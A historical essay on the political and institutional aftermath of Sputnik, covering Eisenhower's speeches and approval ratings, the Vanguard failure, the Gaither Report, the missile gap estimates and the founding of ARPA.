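After the launch of Sputnik 2, the phrase "one small ball" sounded foolish. Four days later, on 7 November, Eisenhower spoke on television from the Oval Office and promised the facts, "the rough with the smooth." He listed American weapons and showed viewers an Army Jupiter missile's nose cone, which had returned from space intact. He said the free world was distinctly stronger overall than the Communist countries, but warned that the United States could fall behind in the years ahead, and repeated the warning for emphasis.

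According to TIME, the Air Force undercut some of the president's good news by scoffing at his claims about its bombers. He had said that jet tankers supported the B-52, but only 30 of those tankers were in service. He had also said that the B-58 would succeed the B-52, but no one had announced a production contract for it, and the Air Force saw the B-58 as a replacement for a smaller plane.

The speech also announced that James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would become the president's special assistant for science and technology. The physicist Isidor Rabi had proposed a science adviser that fall when a committee of scientists met with Eisenhower, and the committee now moved into the White House with Killian. Killian attended meetings of the cabinet and the National Security Council, and Eisenhower came to trust him as much as almost any other adviser.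 William Holaday, who already oversaw missiles at the Pentagon, received new authority to stop the armed services from blocking one another.

On 13 November Eisenhower gave a second address, in Oklahoma City. The text, *Radio and Television Address to the American People on "Our Future Security"* (Eisenhower 1957), contains his best argument for calm: it would be some time before either country's long-range missiles had even a small fraction of the destructive power of the American bomber force. But he also said that the Soviet Union had more scientists and engineers than the United States and was training them much faster. A Russian finishing high school had taken five years of physics and ten of mathematics. He said that his advisers considered the shortage of scientists a more urgent problem than producing missiles.

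This was unlikely to calm anyone. At the meeting where Rabi proposed a science adviser, Eisenhower had said that people were alarmed and thinking about science, and that perhaps this alarm could be put to use. He was trying to calm people about missiles while using their alarm to improve science education, and the second aim worked against the first. Newspaper reactions to the two speeches ranged from harsh criticism to lukewarm praise. He had planned a third speech, in Cleveland, but his stroke on 25 November prevented it.

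### A rocket test becomes a promise

Meanwhile, the White House had set itself up for a much worse embarrassment. In early October, Holaday and Project Vanguard's director, John Hagen, briefed Eisenhower on the rocket they hoped to launch in December. It would be the first complete Vanguard to fly and was meant to test the launcher. It would carry a four-pound satellite, but Hagen said he would regard an orbit as "a bonus."

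In his written statement of 9 October, Eisenhower promised only that the first of several test vehicles was planned for December. But when a reporter at the press conference asked about the satellite planned for December, he replied that the plan for the first one was "just merely to let it orbit," which gave listeners good reason to expect a satellite by Christmas. NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3*, a history of the project, is too lenient on him when it puts most of the blame for that expectation on reporters for failing to distinguish a promised launch from a promised orbit.

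Hagen and his staff felt they had to treat the newspaper stories as an order. They sped up the work and left out a protective coating that one engineer wanted inside the second-stage engine, although that engine played no part in the later failure. Thousands of people traveled to Cape Canaveral, and local stores ran out of binoculars. On 4 December the crew called off the first attempt because of a frozen valve, high winds and exhaustion.

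This postponement alone led John Foster Dulles to tell the National Security Council the next day that the country had suffered a disaster. Eisenhower wanted to stop the publicity but had no idea how. He asked whether the rocket could be launched from a desert or at least shielded from view. Also on 5 December, an executive of the company that built the rocket publicly predicted that it would not reach orbit, but it was far too late to lower expectations. The rocket exploded the following morning. Soviet delegates at the United Nations asked the Americans whether they wanted to apply for aid to backward nations.

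Killian then reviewed the government's publicity rules in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. He noted that guidelines issued on 1 November had told officials to avoid "arousing unfounded expectations" about launch dates and the chances of orbit. The president had already been raising such expectations for three weeks. Killian also found that the press could detect any major launch from the Cape and that no other site was safe to use. The most he could do was have one Pentagon office control what officials told reporters about the tests.

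### His approval ratings

Eisenhower's popularity was falling well before Sputnik, as Gallup's *Presidential Approval Ratings* shows.

| Poll dates | Approval | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14–19 December 1956 | 79% | He had won reelection the month before |
| 15–20 March 1957 | 65% | |
| 19–24 September 1957 | 59% | He sent troops to Little Rock on the last day of the poll |
| 10–15 October 1957 | 57% | Sputnik 1 and the press conference |
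| 7–12 November 1957 | 58% | Sputnik 2 and the first televised address |
| 2–7 January 1958 | 60% | The Vanguard explosion |
| 14–19 February 1958 | 54% | Explorer 1 |
| 27 March–1 April 1958 | 48% | The lowest rating of his presidency |

Eisenhower's approval rating fell 22 points between December 1956 and October 1957, but 20 of those points were lost before Sputnik's launch. The remaining two-point drop is within a poll's normal margin of error. It spans both Sputnik and the sending of troops to Little Rock, so neither event can have lowered his rating much unless the other raised it. A month after the Vanguard explosion, his rating was slightly higher than before Sputnik.

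Eisenhower's approval rating next fell sharply between January and March 1958, when the United States had a satellite in orbit. The recession is a better explanation for this fall than Sputnik. The Globalist notes that by early October 1957 the Dow Jones index of stock prices had dropped 21 percent since July, and unemployment was rising. This explanation rests on the timing, because approval ratings do not record people's reasons. When TIME reported in 1958 that his rating had fallen to 52 percent, it linked the earlier 57 percent to Little Rock and did not mention Sputnik. American Heritage says his popularity had fallen to 50 percent by late 1957, but no Gallup poll that year put him below 57.

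A survey by the pollster Claude Robinson also found no further drop after Sputnik. Asked why the country was behind in missiles, 39 percent of his respondents said Eisenhower had failed to provide leadership, while 69 percent blamed science education. Most Americans had not panicked in October and did not turn against the president afterward. The people he failed to reassure were mainly in Congress and the press.

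### Would the secrets have helped?

Eisenhower thought he could have calmed the country better if he had been free to discuss secret intelligence. U-2 planes had been photographing the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet since 1956. He knew from the pictures that the Soviets were still in the early stages of testing their ICBM and had made no preparations to deploy it. Allen Dulles advised him to tell Americans that the United States could photograph the Soviet Union at will. Eisenhower refused, and only hinted in a letter to a friend that there were facts that would allay people's fears.

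Eisenhower had serious reasons to keep the U-2 flights secret. They violated Soviet airspace, and he admitted that he would consider similar flights over the United States an act of war. Announcing them could have ruined his dealings with Khrushchev over Berlin and nuclear testing, and might have pushed the Soviets to spend more on weapons. The Soviets already knew about the planes but could not yet shoot them down, so the secrecy mostly kept the American public from knowing. But it also spared Khrushchev a public humiliation, which would have been harder for him to tolerate than a secret one.

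Disclosure probably would not have ended the argument. Eisenhower had other good news that did not depend on the U-2. On 28 December 1957 Killian gave him a progress report on American missiles and satellites. According to a summary in National Security Council records, the report concluded that missile development was technically satisfactory. The summary also refers to the "so-called failures" of test flights. Kistiakowsky, in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian*, wrote for a panel of missile experts that progress had been faster than anyone expected in 1953–54. Eisenhower could have published these judgments, and he had already made much the same point when he held up the nose cone in November. But his critics believed that the Soviets were ahead, and evidence of American progress could not disprove this.

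Only evidence about Soviet missiles could calm the country, and the U-2 flights supplied less of it than Eisenhower's defenders sometimes imply. Even after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960 and the flights became public, the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop argued, according to American Heritage, that the planes had photographed only the main railroad lines and could have missed missiles elsewhere. The Alsops admitted their mistake only after satellites had photographed the whole Soviet Union. Disclosing the flights in 1957 would probably have weakened the case for alarm without defeating it, because Eisenhower would have faced the same objection with fewer photographs to answer it.

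### What he resisted and what he conceded

Eisenhower refused to call the special session of Congress that Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri demanded, and he ignored Nixon's private advice to declare that money was no object. He warned against any "hasty and extraordinary effort" driven by sudden fear. When a Republican senator argued for sending a probe to the Moon, Eisenhower said he would rather have a good Redstone missile, and added, "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!"

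Eisenhower gave way on other issues. The defense budget rose by about $2 billion, more than he thought necessary but less than the $3–5 billion a year that the Gaither Report, a secret study of nuclear defense, had recommended. He accepted a larger federal role in education and, after some reluctance, a civilian space agency. He had said in Oklahoma City that more money could not significantly speed up long-range missile development, but within months his new secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, reported in *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* that every ballistic missile program but one had been accelerated.

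Some of this acceleration had technical reasons. Officials explained in the Office of the Historian's *Presentation on the U.S. Ballistic Missiles Program at the 353d NSC Meeting* that they had sped up Polaris, a submarine missile, because its tests had gone well. But Eisenhower's tone had also changed. In January he told Congress in *State of the Union 1958* (Eisenhower 1958) that many Americans were troubled and that everyone knew the dangers were real.

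Many contemporaries thought Eisenhower complacent. Robert Hotz of *Aviation Week* objected to a few leaders making such decisions "in an ivory tower or on a golf course." Time's *Project Vanguard* was fairer, noting that months before Sputnik, Hagen had denied being in a race, so the White House had not invented this claim as an excuse. But it still blamed the administration for a "costly failure of imagination."

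Historians have treated Eisenhower better. Ambrose called his calm "one of his finest hours" and thought it saved the country countless billions of dollars. Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge*, agreed that Eisenhower was right to refuse hasty or extreme measures, but thought he had failed a crucial test of leadership by not convincing Americans that all was well. The approval ratings weaken this criticism. If most of the public was fairly calm and did not blame the president for Sputnik, his failure to persuade was smaller than Divine suggests, though it mattered because Congress controlled the budget.

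Yanek Mieczkowski is more favorable to Eisenhower in *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment*. He argues that politicians and journalists created the panic for their own purposes, and notes that the United States had launched 31 satellites by the time Eisenhower left office, compared with nine for the Soviet Union. But he agrees with Divine that Eisenhower's low-key style hurt him, and he faults the president for not seeing that much of the Cold War was a contest for prestige. He thinks Eisenhower could have avoided much of the trouble if in 1955 he had approved the Army's proposal to launch a satellite before the Soviet Union did.

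In *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment*, a review of the book, Wang (2016) doubts this. Eisenhower had good reasons to prefer a civilian-looking rocket, and although nobody complained when a military one launched Explorer 1, people might have if it had flown before Sputnik. Wang also asks whether presidents should care about prestige as much as Mieczkowski wants, since the same concern may have helped draw Kennedy and Johnson into Vietnam. Even so, the criticism of the 1955 decision is stronger than the criticism of the speeches, because by October 1957 Eisenhower had to explain why the United States was second, and no speech could have helped him as much as launching the first satellite.

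## The Gaither Report, the Senate hearings and the missile gap

Eisenhower's critics cared about Sputnik mainly as evidence of Soviet missile capability. Within weeks many argued that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy the American bomber force on the ground. Senator Styles Bridges of New Hampshire, whom Wilkinson quotes, said the launch showed that the Soviets had "the same type of technical knowledge" that an ICBM requires. That was true, but a successful attack on the bombers would have required much more than that knowledge.

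### From a satellite to a surprise attack

The bombers belonged to the Air Force's Strategic Air Command (SAC), and the United States relied on them to deter a nuclear war. Written out in full, the argument that Sputnik put them in danger has five steps:

1. A rocket that can orbit a heavy satellite can carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.
2. The warhead will survive reentry and land close enough to an air base to destroy it.
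3. The Soviet Union has, or soon will have, enough missiles to attack all the bases.
4. It can fire them together with little warning.
5. The bombers will still be on the ground when the missiles arrive.

Sputnik was good evidence only for the claim about the rocket's power. The Soviet dummy warheads had not yet survived reentry. A scientific satellite is useful in many different orbits, so launching one required less accuracy than bringing a warhead down near a particular runway.

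The launch did not show how many missiles the Soviets had or how ready they were to fire, and the argument turned out to be badly wrong on both points. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap, describe the R-7 as an unwieldy weapon that needed a massive infrastructure. Its super-cold propellant could not stay in the missile for long, so crews could not keep a large force of R-7s waiting to fire. The Soviets deployed the R-7 at only one operational site. SAC could also protect many of its bombers by keeping crews ready to take off within minutes.

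### The Gaither Report

The Gaither Report, the best-known official warning about the bombers, began as a study of fallout shelters. On 4 April 1957, six months before Sputnik 1, the National Security Council ordered several studies of civil defense. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, more than 90 people worked on the shelter study, which H. Rowan Gaither led until he fell ill in September. Gaither was chairman of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mostly for the Air Force. The council heard the panel's report on 7 November, the day of Eisenhower's first televised address on science and defense.

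The Gaither Report, printed by the Joint Committee on Defense Production as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), ranks measures by their value for the money. The panel put bombers and missiles first because it had concluded that preventing a war would do more for civilians than shelters and air defenses could. It wanted to get perhaps 500 bombers into the air within the available warning time, spread the rest over more airfields and build blast-resistant shelters for many of them. It also wanted to increase the planned number of ICBMs from 80 to 600, and the number of intermediate-range missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from overseas bases, from 60 to 240. It proposed about tripling the planned fleet of six Polaris missile submarines.

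These measures would cost $19.09 billion over five years, on top of a defense budget of $38 billion a year. A lower-priority group, which included nationwide fallout shelters, would cost another $25.13 billion. In 1961, the most expensive year, the full program would have raised defense spending by nearly a third.

The panel based its urgency on a timetable. It judged that the United States could still make a decisive attack on the Soviet Union, but that by 1959 the Soviets might have ICBMs against which SAC would be "almost completely vulnerable." It expected the danger to last until 1961 or 1962. But the panel complained of having "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities. It took its forecasts from the intelligence agencies, so the timetable depended on the accuracy of their estimates of Soviet missiles.

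Eisenhower kept the report secret. The National Guardian (1958), a left-wing weekly, reported that several panel members had wanted to publish it "to alert the people." After reporters asked, the White House confirmed on 25 November that the group existed, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Attack Defences*. On 20 December *The Washington Post* ran a long account by Chalmers Roberts, and the *New York Herald Tribune* followed two days later. The Press (1957), a New Zealand newspaper, quoted Hagerty as saying of some of the published claims that "the report says just the opposite."

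In January Nixon told the National Security Council that what had appeared in print was "fantastically worse" than the report itself. He added that Roberts had already published most of the recommendations, so releasing them would do little harm. Robert Cutler, the president's national security assistant, vehemently opposed releasing even a summary. Nixon agreed with him that the timetable had to stay secret, because disclosing it would frighten the allies.

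Nixon was probably right that publishing the recommendations was safe, but the full text would not have reassured the public. The report warned of an "unacceptable" risk if the country failed to act at once. The government did not declassify it until 1973.

### The Johnson hearings

Lyndon Johnson of Texas, the Democratic leader in the Senate, heard about Sputnik while entertaining friends at his ranch. An aide recalled that he began planning an investigation that night. According to American Spacecraft, he saw the satellite as both an important national issue and a way to advance his career and his party. He could hold hearings through the Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, which he chaired.

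The Senate hearings opened on 25 November 1957 and lasted six weeks. NASA's *60 years ago* reports 73 expert witnesses and more than 1,300 pages of testimony. Johnson told the opening session that American supremacy "and even our equality" had been challenged, and that the goal was to find out what to do. According to Time's *Unpleasant Information*, the first witness, the physicist Edward Teller, testified for four hours and gave a pessimistic estimate of American strength.

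The senators also heard secret intelligence. Allen Dulles (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles)*, compared the Gaither Report with his closed-session testimony to the subcommittee on 26 and 27 November. He found that the senators had received far more detail about Soviet forces than the report contained, but he had not given them the panel's comparisons of Soviet and American strength or its timetable. Johnson's subcommittee therefore already knew most of what the government believed about Soviet missiles when the newspapers began printing the leaks, and the leaks mainly added the alarming comparison.

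### Who stood to gain

The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, explains that more Soviet missiles meant more targets for American bombers and missiles. A larger Soviet force would also destroy more American weapons in a first strike, so the Air Force could ask for spares. The Army and the Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and their intelligence branches consistently estimated that the Soviets had fewer missiles.

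Contractors had an interest too. Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, which built the Atlas ICBM, and had been an assistant to Stuart Symington when Symington was secretary of the Air Force. By 1958 Symington was a Democratic senator preparing to run for president, and Lanphier told him that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests.

Symington took Lanphier to see Allen Dulles that August. Dulles said the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs. Lanphier replied that this could not be right. The official estimate gave the Soviets 100 missiles by about 1960, and in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable. Lanphier was right that the test count did not fit the estimate, but he wrongly concluded that the count was too low. An interagency committee under an Air Force colonel found nothing to support his claim, and suggested that his sources had also counted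 tests of shorter-range missiles. Over the following months Dulles and his staff came to suspect that the estimate was wrong.

In a letter he gave Eisenhower on 29 August, Symington said that the intelligence agencies were misleading the president. He may well have believed it, since he had heard mainly the Air Force's figures and knew nothing of the U-2 flights. Symington, Convair and the Air Force all benefited from the belief in a missile gap, so they had little reason to check whether it was real.

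### The estimates

Before the missile gap there was a bomber gap. In 1956 the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 long-range bombers within about five years. CIA economists then studied photographs of the tail numbers on bombers at the Moscow factory. They found numbers ending in 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 25 to 29, and concluded that the factory was building planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed. This meant the forecast was about twice as high as it should have been.

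Kaplan argues that Sputnik rescued the Air Force from this embarrassment. The Air Force could say that the Soviets had switched from bombers to missiles, and it applied the old figure of 500 to the new weapon. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates at the CIA, gave a different account in the American Archive's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986). He says that 100 and 500 were arbitrary numbers, and that analysts had estimated the earliest dates by which the Soviets might reach them. The two accounts are compatible, because someone had to choose the round number. The early estimates gave dates by which the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles if it tried, but politicians quoted them as predictions that it would.

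The table compares the main estimates with the number of launchers the CIA later counted. The December 1957 figures are from Stoertz's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (CIA, 1970), and the August 1958 figures are from Military Wiki. The September 1961 figures are from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The rest are from Bird and Bird's collection.

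| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 | |
| August 1958 | 500 possible in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest | |
| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers | 350–450 on launchers; Air Force 640 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy about 50; Air Force about 200 | Army and Navy 200; CIA 400; Air Force 700 |
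| June 1961 | 50–100; Army and Navy "a few"; Air Force at least 120 | 150–300; Army and Navy 100–200; Air Force 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 at the time of writing; Air Force about 50 | 75–125; Air Force about 250 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 91 |

The February 1960 forecast of Soviet missiles was at least 35 times too high for 1961. The Army and Navy came closest, but this doesn't prove they were better analysts. The CIA ignored their figures partly because low estimates so obviously helped the two services' budgets, and the Navy's intelligence chief had earlier refused to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb.

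### Proving that missiles were not there

Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had organized the mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June. The Soviets had in fact built a powerful ICBM and were testing it, and American analysts could not see most of the places where they might have deployed it.

The evidence against a large Soviet ICBM force was mostly the absence of activity that such a force would have required. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but the Soviets conducted 15. The panel concluded that the program was moving at a "deliberate" pace and was not a crash program. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated that a force of 500 ICBMs would have needed as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find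 evidence of such a workforce. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the known test range and classed four other sites as possible.

The Air Force thought this showed how well the Soviets could hide their missiles. SAC's intelligence officers said in briefings that missiles were concealed in barn silos and medieval monasteries. This argument is hard to refute, because the missiles could always be somewhere that hasn't been searched.

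Lower estimates also caused political trouble. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, who had replaced McElroy as secretary of defense, said there was no missile gap, explaining that analysts were now judging what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. A year earlier McElroy had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Johnson called Allen Dulles before two Senate committees to explain why "the yardstick" had changed. Dulles said the new figures reflected new evidence, not just a new yardstick. He was largely right, though even his new figures were far too high, but to outsiders it looked as if the administration had eliminated the gap by redefining it.

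Satellites settled the question. In August 1960 the CIA's Corona program returned its first film from orbit, with more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev's great missile force was a bluff. Photographs taken that summer showed that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites. On 21 September American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Sputnik had made the supposed missile gap famous, but it also helped to disprove it by setting the precedent that let American satellites pass over the Soviet Union.

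According to the September 1961 estimate, the Soviet leaders had probably decided around 1958 to build only a few of the cumbersome R-7 intercontinental missiles and wait for a better one. They had put more effort into shorter-range weapons, with 250 to 300 launchers in service, most of them aimed at America's allies in Europe.

### What the United States built

The Gaither Report is useful for measuring the American build-up because it records what the government was planning in late 1957.

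| Weapon | Planned in late 1957 | Gaither proposal | Built |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 80 | 600 | 1,054 in service by 1967 |
| Polaris submarines | 6 | About 18 | 41 in service by 1967 |
| Intermediate-range missiles overseas | 60 | 240 | 105, all withdrawn by 1963 |

The United States built far more ICBMs and submarines than the Gaither panel, famous for its alarmism, had recommended. Some of this growth would have come without Sputnik, because the 80 ICBMs and 6 submarines planned before it were only a first batch.

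Most of the weapons began while Eisenhower was president, and Atlas, Titan (a second ICBM) and Polaris were under way before Sputnik. In 1958 he approved Minuteman, a solid-fuel ICBM that could sit in an underground silo for years and cost much less to keep ready. He also let SAC spread out its bombers and keep some in the air. But he turned down the shelters and most of the Gaither panel's spending, even though his budget office told the National Security Council that the government could pay for the top-priority measures over five years and still run a surplus.

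Eisenhower was confident partly because he had asked Goodpaster to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster reviewed the old estimates and found a chain of assumptions about factories, including a factory the Soviets had never built. After that, Eisenhower was slow to believe in another gap.

Kennedy had attacked the administration over the missile gap in the 1960 campaign. In February 1961 his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that there was no gap, and the story reached the front pages. Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress the next month for faster work on Polaris, more capacity to build Minutemen and more bombers on alert. He also asked for large sums for fallout shelters, which Congress refused. Nearly all the thousand Minutemen went into their silos after the September 1961 estimate, when the government knew the United States was ahead. In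 the spring of 1963 Kennedy was still asking his staff for a history of how the mistake had happened.

Sputnik had little effect on when the first ICBMs arrived. The Gaither panel expected them in 1959, and Atlas entered service that year. There is stronger evidence that Sputnik sped up Polaris. The panel said the first Polaris submarines were due in 1963 and hoped to gain a year, but the first one went on patrol in November 1960. Successful tests also explain part of that early arrival.

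Experts were also alarmed about the bombers before Sputnik. On 30 September 1957, four days before the launch, an Air Force panel warned that by 1963 the Soviets might be able to destroy most American nuclear forces by aiming three missiles at each base. RAND had already made a similar case in a secret study. The Soviet ICBM test in August would have worried the government even if no satellite had followed.

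The CIA's history attributes the missile gap to the Soviet missile tests and space launches together, and to public comparisons with American plans, and says the agency's estimates "contributed" to the crisis but did not cause it. This conclusion suits the CIA, whose estimates supplied nearly all the numbers, but the history is right that public events mattered. Unlike the August missile test, Sputnik caught the public's attention. It turned a secret argument among experts into an election issue, and Kennedy came into office having promised to close the gap. Sputnik probably affected the build-up mainly by increasing the number of missiles, through the politics of 1958 to 1960. Nobody can say how many of the 1,054 missiles were due to those politics, because the Air Force wanted a large force anyway and Minuteman made one affordable.

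### The Soviet answer

For four years Khrushchev got much of the benefit of a missile force without paying for one. The bluff failed in October 1961, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced during a crisis over Berlin that the United States had the stronger nuclear force. The Soviets had few missiles that could reach America but plenty that could reach Europe, and in 1962 Khrushchev began moving some of the shorter-range ones to Cuba. Historians disagree about how much he did this to make up for the American lead and how much to protect Cuba. He withdrew them after the most dangerous confrontation of the Cold War, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove similar American missiles from Turkey.

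The Soviet Union then built the ICBMs that Americans had feared. It had 38 launchers in mid-1962 and 91 a year later. In 1972, when the two countries agreed to freeze their launcher numbers, it had about 1,600 built or under construction, while the United States had 1,054.

The Joint Committee on Defense Production compared this rivalry to a ratchet, in which fear that the other side might pull ahead drove both to build ever larger arsenals. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) likewise traces lasting patterns of the arms race to the missile gap. The American build-up surely gave Soviet planners a reason to build more, but they would probably have built a large force anyway, though perhaps a smaller one and more slowly. They had started on their second generation of missiles in about 1958, well before Kennedy's expansion, and American analysts believed in 1961 that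 they already wanted several hundred launchers.

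## ARPA: a new research agency inside the Pentagon

The rivalry among the armed services that distorted the missile estimates also wasted money. Nobody had settled which service would operate the new missiles and satellites, so each developed its own, hoping this would win it the role. By 1957 the Air Force and the Army had nearly identical intermediate-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, and competing plans for shooting down Soviet missiles. After Sputnik both services also claimed space, and Army officers wanted orders to take the Moon, which they called "the high ground".

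Neil McElroy, who had run the soap company Procter & Gamble, became secretary of defense five days after the launch. He responded to the rivalry by creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which added "Defense" to its name in 1972 and is now DARPA.

### A proposal the services opposed

On 5 November 1957, two days after Sputnik 2, the services told McElroy how they would organize military space work. The Air Force and the Army each asked for all of it. The Navy, which had no chance of getting it all, suggested a joint organization. The next day McElroy asked the Pentagon's chief lawyer whether he could put satellites and missile defense under a new unit in his own office, and the lawyer said he could.

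The idea had precedents. In 1954 a House subcommittee recommended that the defense secretary's office run its own basic research program, but the recommendation had no effect. McElroy had kept a similar small research group at Procter & Gamble, and in autumn 1957 the physicist Ernest Lawrence and the president of the chemical company Monsanto urged him to create a strong research agency. Killian, the president's science adviser, later said that nobody in the White House had invented ARPA but that everyone there encouraged it.

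McElroy told a House subcommittee on 20 November that the agency would be responsible for "the vast weapon systems of the future." This alarmed the services more than losing a few satellite projects. Whoever developed a weapon could influence who got to use it, and under Eisenhower's tight budgets the agency's money would probably come out of the services' own.

The Army, the Navy and the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied within days that they wanted to limit the agency to satellites and missile defense, and all the services objected to letting it "manage" or "operate" anything. McElroy agreed that the agency would normally use the services' contracting offices, but he kept its right to sign its own contracts and his right to give it other projects. Early in December, Associated Press' *Pentagon Will Establish Agency To Direct New Weapons Study* (1957) reported that the agency would open before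 the end of the month and work on "weapons still undreamed of by the armed forces."

Creating ARPA took two months. The Joint Chiefs objected in writing. The Air Force set up its own space directorate while McElroy was in Europe, and he made the service withdraw it. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, told senators that ARPA would be "a very great mistake."

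The Air Force argued that the service that would use a weapon should develop it from the start, so that it could plan production, training and bases at the same time. This approach worked well for a missile that the Air Force already wanted, but it was no help with a project that two services wanted or that no service wanted.

Eisenhower decided the matter. He had long been angry about the services' duplicate missiles, and in his State of the Union message of 9 January 1958 he said of their rivalries that "America wants them stopped." Carl Vinson, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, still doubted that McElroy could create ARPA without a new law. McElroy signed the directive founding it on 7 February. Five days later, a law took effect that gave the secretary of defense authority to run advanced research projects but did not mention ARPA by name.

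### Half a billion dollars

McElroy chose Roy Johnson, a vice president of General Electric, as ARPA's first director. Johnson gave up a salary of $158,000 for one of $18,000. He admitted that he knew nothing about space. The chief scientist was Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Most of the early technical staff came on loan from industry. ARPA never built laboratories, and even in the 1960s it seldom had more than a hundred professional staff. It paid others to do the research, usually through the services' contracting offices. This arrangement began largely as a concession to the services and later became famous as a model of lean management.

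Johnson and York had worked together for only about a month when they had to present a budget for the fiscal year beginning in July 1958. They asked for $520 million, and Congress approved it.

| Purpose | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Defense against ICBMs | 157.4 |
| Reconnaissance satellites | 152.0 |
| Other military space technology | 138.2 |
| Scientific satellites and lunar probes | 72.0 |
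| Running the agency | 0.4 |

Much of this money went to existing programs. ARPA took over satellite programs that the services had started, and about $57 million of the missile defense money went straight back to the Army for Nike-Zeus, its antimissile system. The space technology budget also covered some strange ideas, including a rocket driven by a series of nuclear explosions.

One early ARPA project was purely a reply to Sputnik. In December 1958 the agency put an entire Atlas missile into orbit so that the United States could claim a satellite as heavy as the Soviet ones. York disliked the project because nearly all of the weight was empty rocket. Eisenhower, tired of public failures, said he would cancel the launch if word of it leaked, and only 88 people knew. The satellite carried a tape recorder and a radio, and a few hours before liftoff Eisenhower decided to record a Christmas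 message. The satellite was already sealed, so engineers transmitted his message to it in orbit, recording over one from the secretary of the Army.

More often ARPA had to refuse the services' requests, which was the job McElroy had created it to do. The services sent it requirements for crewed bombers in orbit, bases on the Moon and vehicles to travel beyond the Moon. ARPA declined to consider anything beyond the Moon and put off lunar projects until at least 1967. It also warned the services that they would have to pay to operate any system they asked for, which would probably cost about ten times as much as developing it.

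### Losing space

ARPA's role in space was insecure from the start. Five days before the Pentagon announced Roy Johnson's appointment as ARPA's director, Eisenhower had asked Killian to recommend whether a military or a civilian organization should run the national space program. In March 1958 the president approved ARPA's first space projects on the condition that a future civilian agency could take them over. Senator Lyndon Johnson called ARPA "a temporary expediency."

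Roy Johnson acted as though it were permanent. He wanted a budget of about a billion dollars a year and a military spacecraft that pilots could fly into orbit and land on a runway. For the fiscal year beginning in July 1959, he asked for $738 million and got $455 million.

ARPA lost its space work in two stages, which Van Atta combines in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* when he writes that it "was spun off within the first year to become NASA." In October 1958 NASA, which grew out of an older aviation research agency, began taking over the scientific satellites. ARPA kept the military satellites for almost another year, until McElroy assigned reconnaissance and missile-warning satellites to the Air Force, navigation satellites to the Navy and communications satellites to the Army on 18 September 1959. York had recommended the change. He was now the Pentagon's director of defense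 research and engineering, a new post with authority over research in all the services, and he outranked Johnson, his former boss. NASA also got Saturn, the large rocket that ARPA had started with Wernher von Braun's team. Johnson left ARPA in November.

Some of the space work proved useful. According to DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*, the TIROS weather satellite, which ARPA began in 1958 and gave to NASA the next year, became the prototype for today's weather satellite systems. But ARPA did not end the services' rivalry. The Bureau of the Budget's examiner for ARPA complained that the services had "uniformly failed to inform ARPA" of their own space projects, some of which were substantial. The Air Force alone had at least $78 million for military space technology in the 1960 fiscal year. York's new post was a better remedy, because he could overrule the services without competing with them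 for projects.

ARPA now had to find another reason to exist, and several of its own officers thought it should close. According to one of them, Johnson had come to believe that the services always neglected problems ten years away, and that a permanent agency should work on them. In September 1959 he sent McElroy a staff paper on what ARPA might do next. ARPA's later role therefore owes a good deal to its need to replace the one it was losing. But the idea was more than an excuse for survival, since Johnson had already told Congress in April 1958 that ARPA would sponsor research "without having to prove an ultimate specific application."

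### Missile defense and the detection of nuclear tests

Missile defense became the largest program, taking 40 to 50 percent of the budget for much of the 1960s. McElroy had given it to ARPA mainly to keep the Air Force from starting an expensive rival to Nike-Zeus. ARPA soon returned Nike-Zeus to the Army and studied the harder problem of decoys. An attacker could release cheap objects that looked like warheads on radar, and the defender would have about a minute to tell them apart. In 1959 ARPA was already worried that an attacker could win by bankrupting the defender if the defense had to spend a million dollars for every hundred the attacker spent.

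This research produced much better radars and strong evidence that Nike-Zeus would not work well enough. ARPA, founded in a panic about Soviet missiles, thus helped stop the country from deploying a poor defense against them. The same program also helped American warheads get past Soviet defenses, so its effect on the arms race was mixed.

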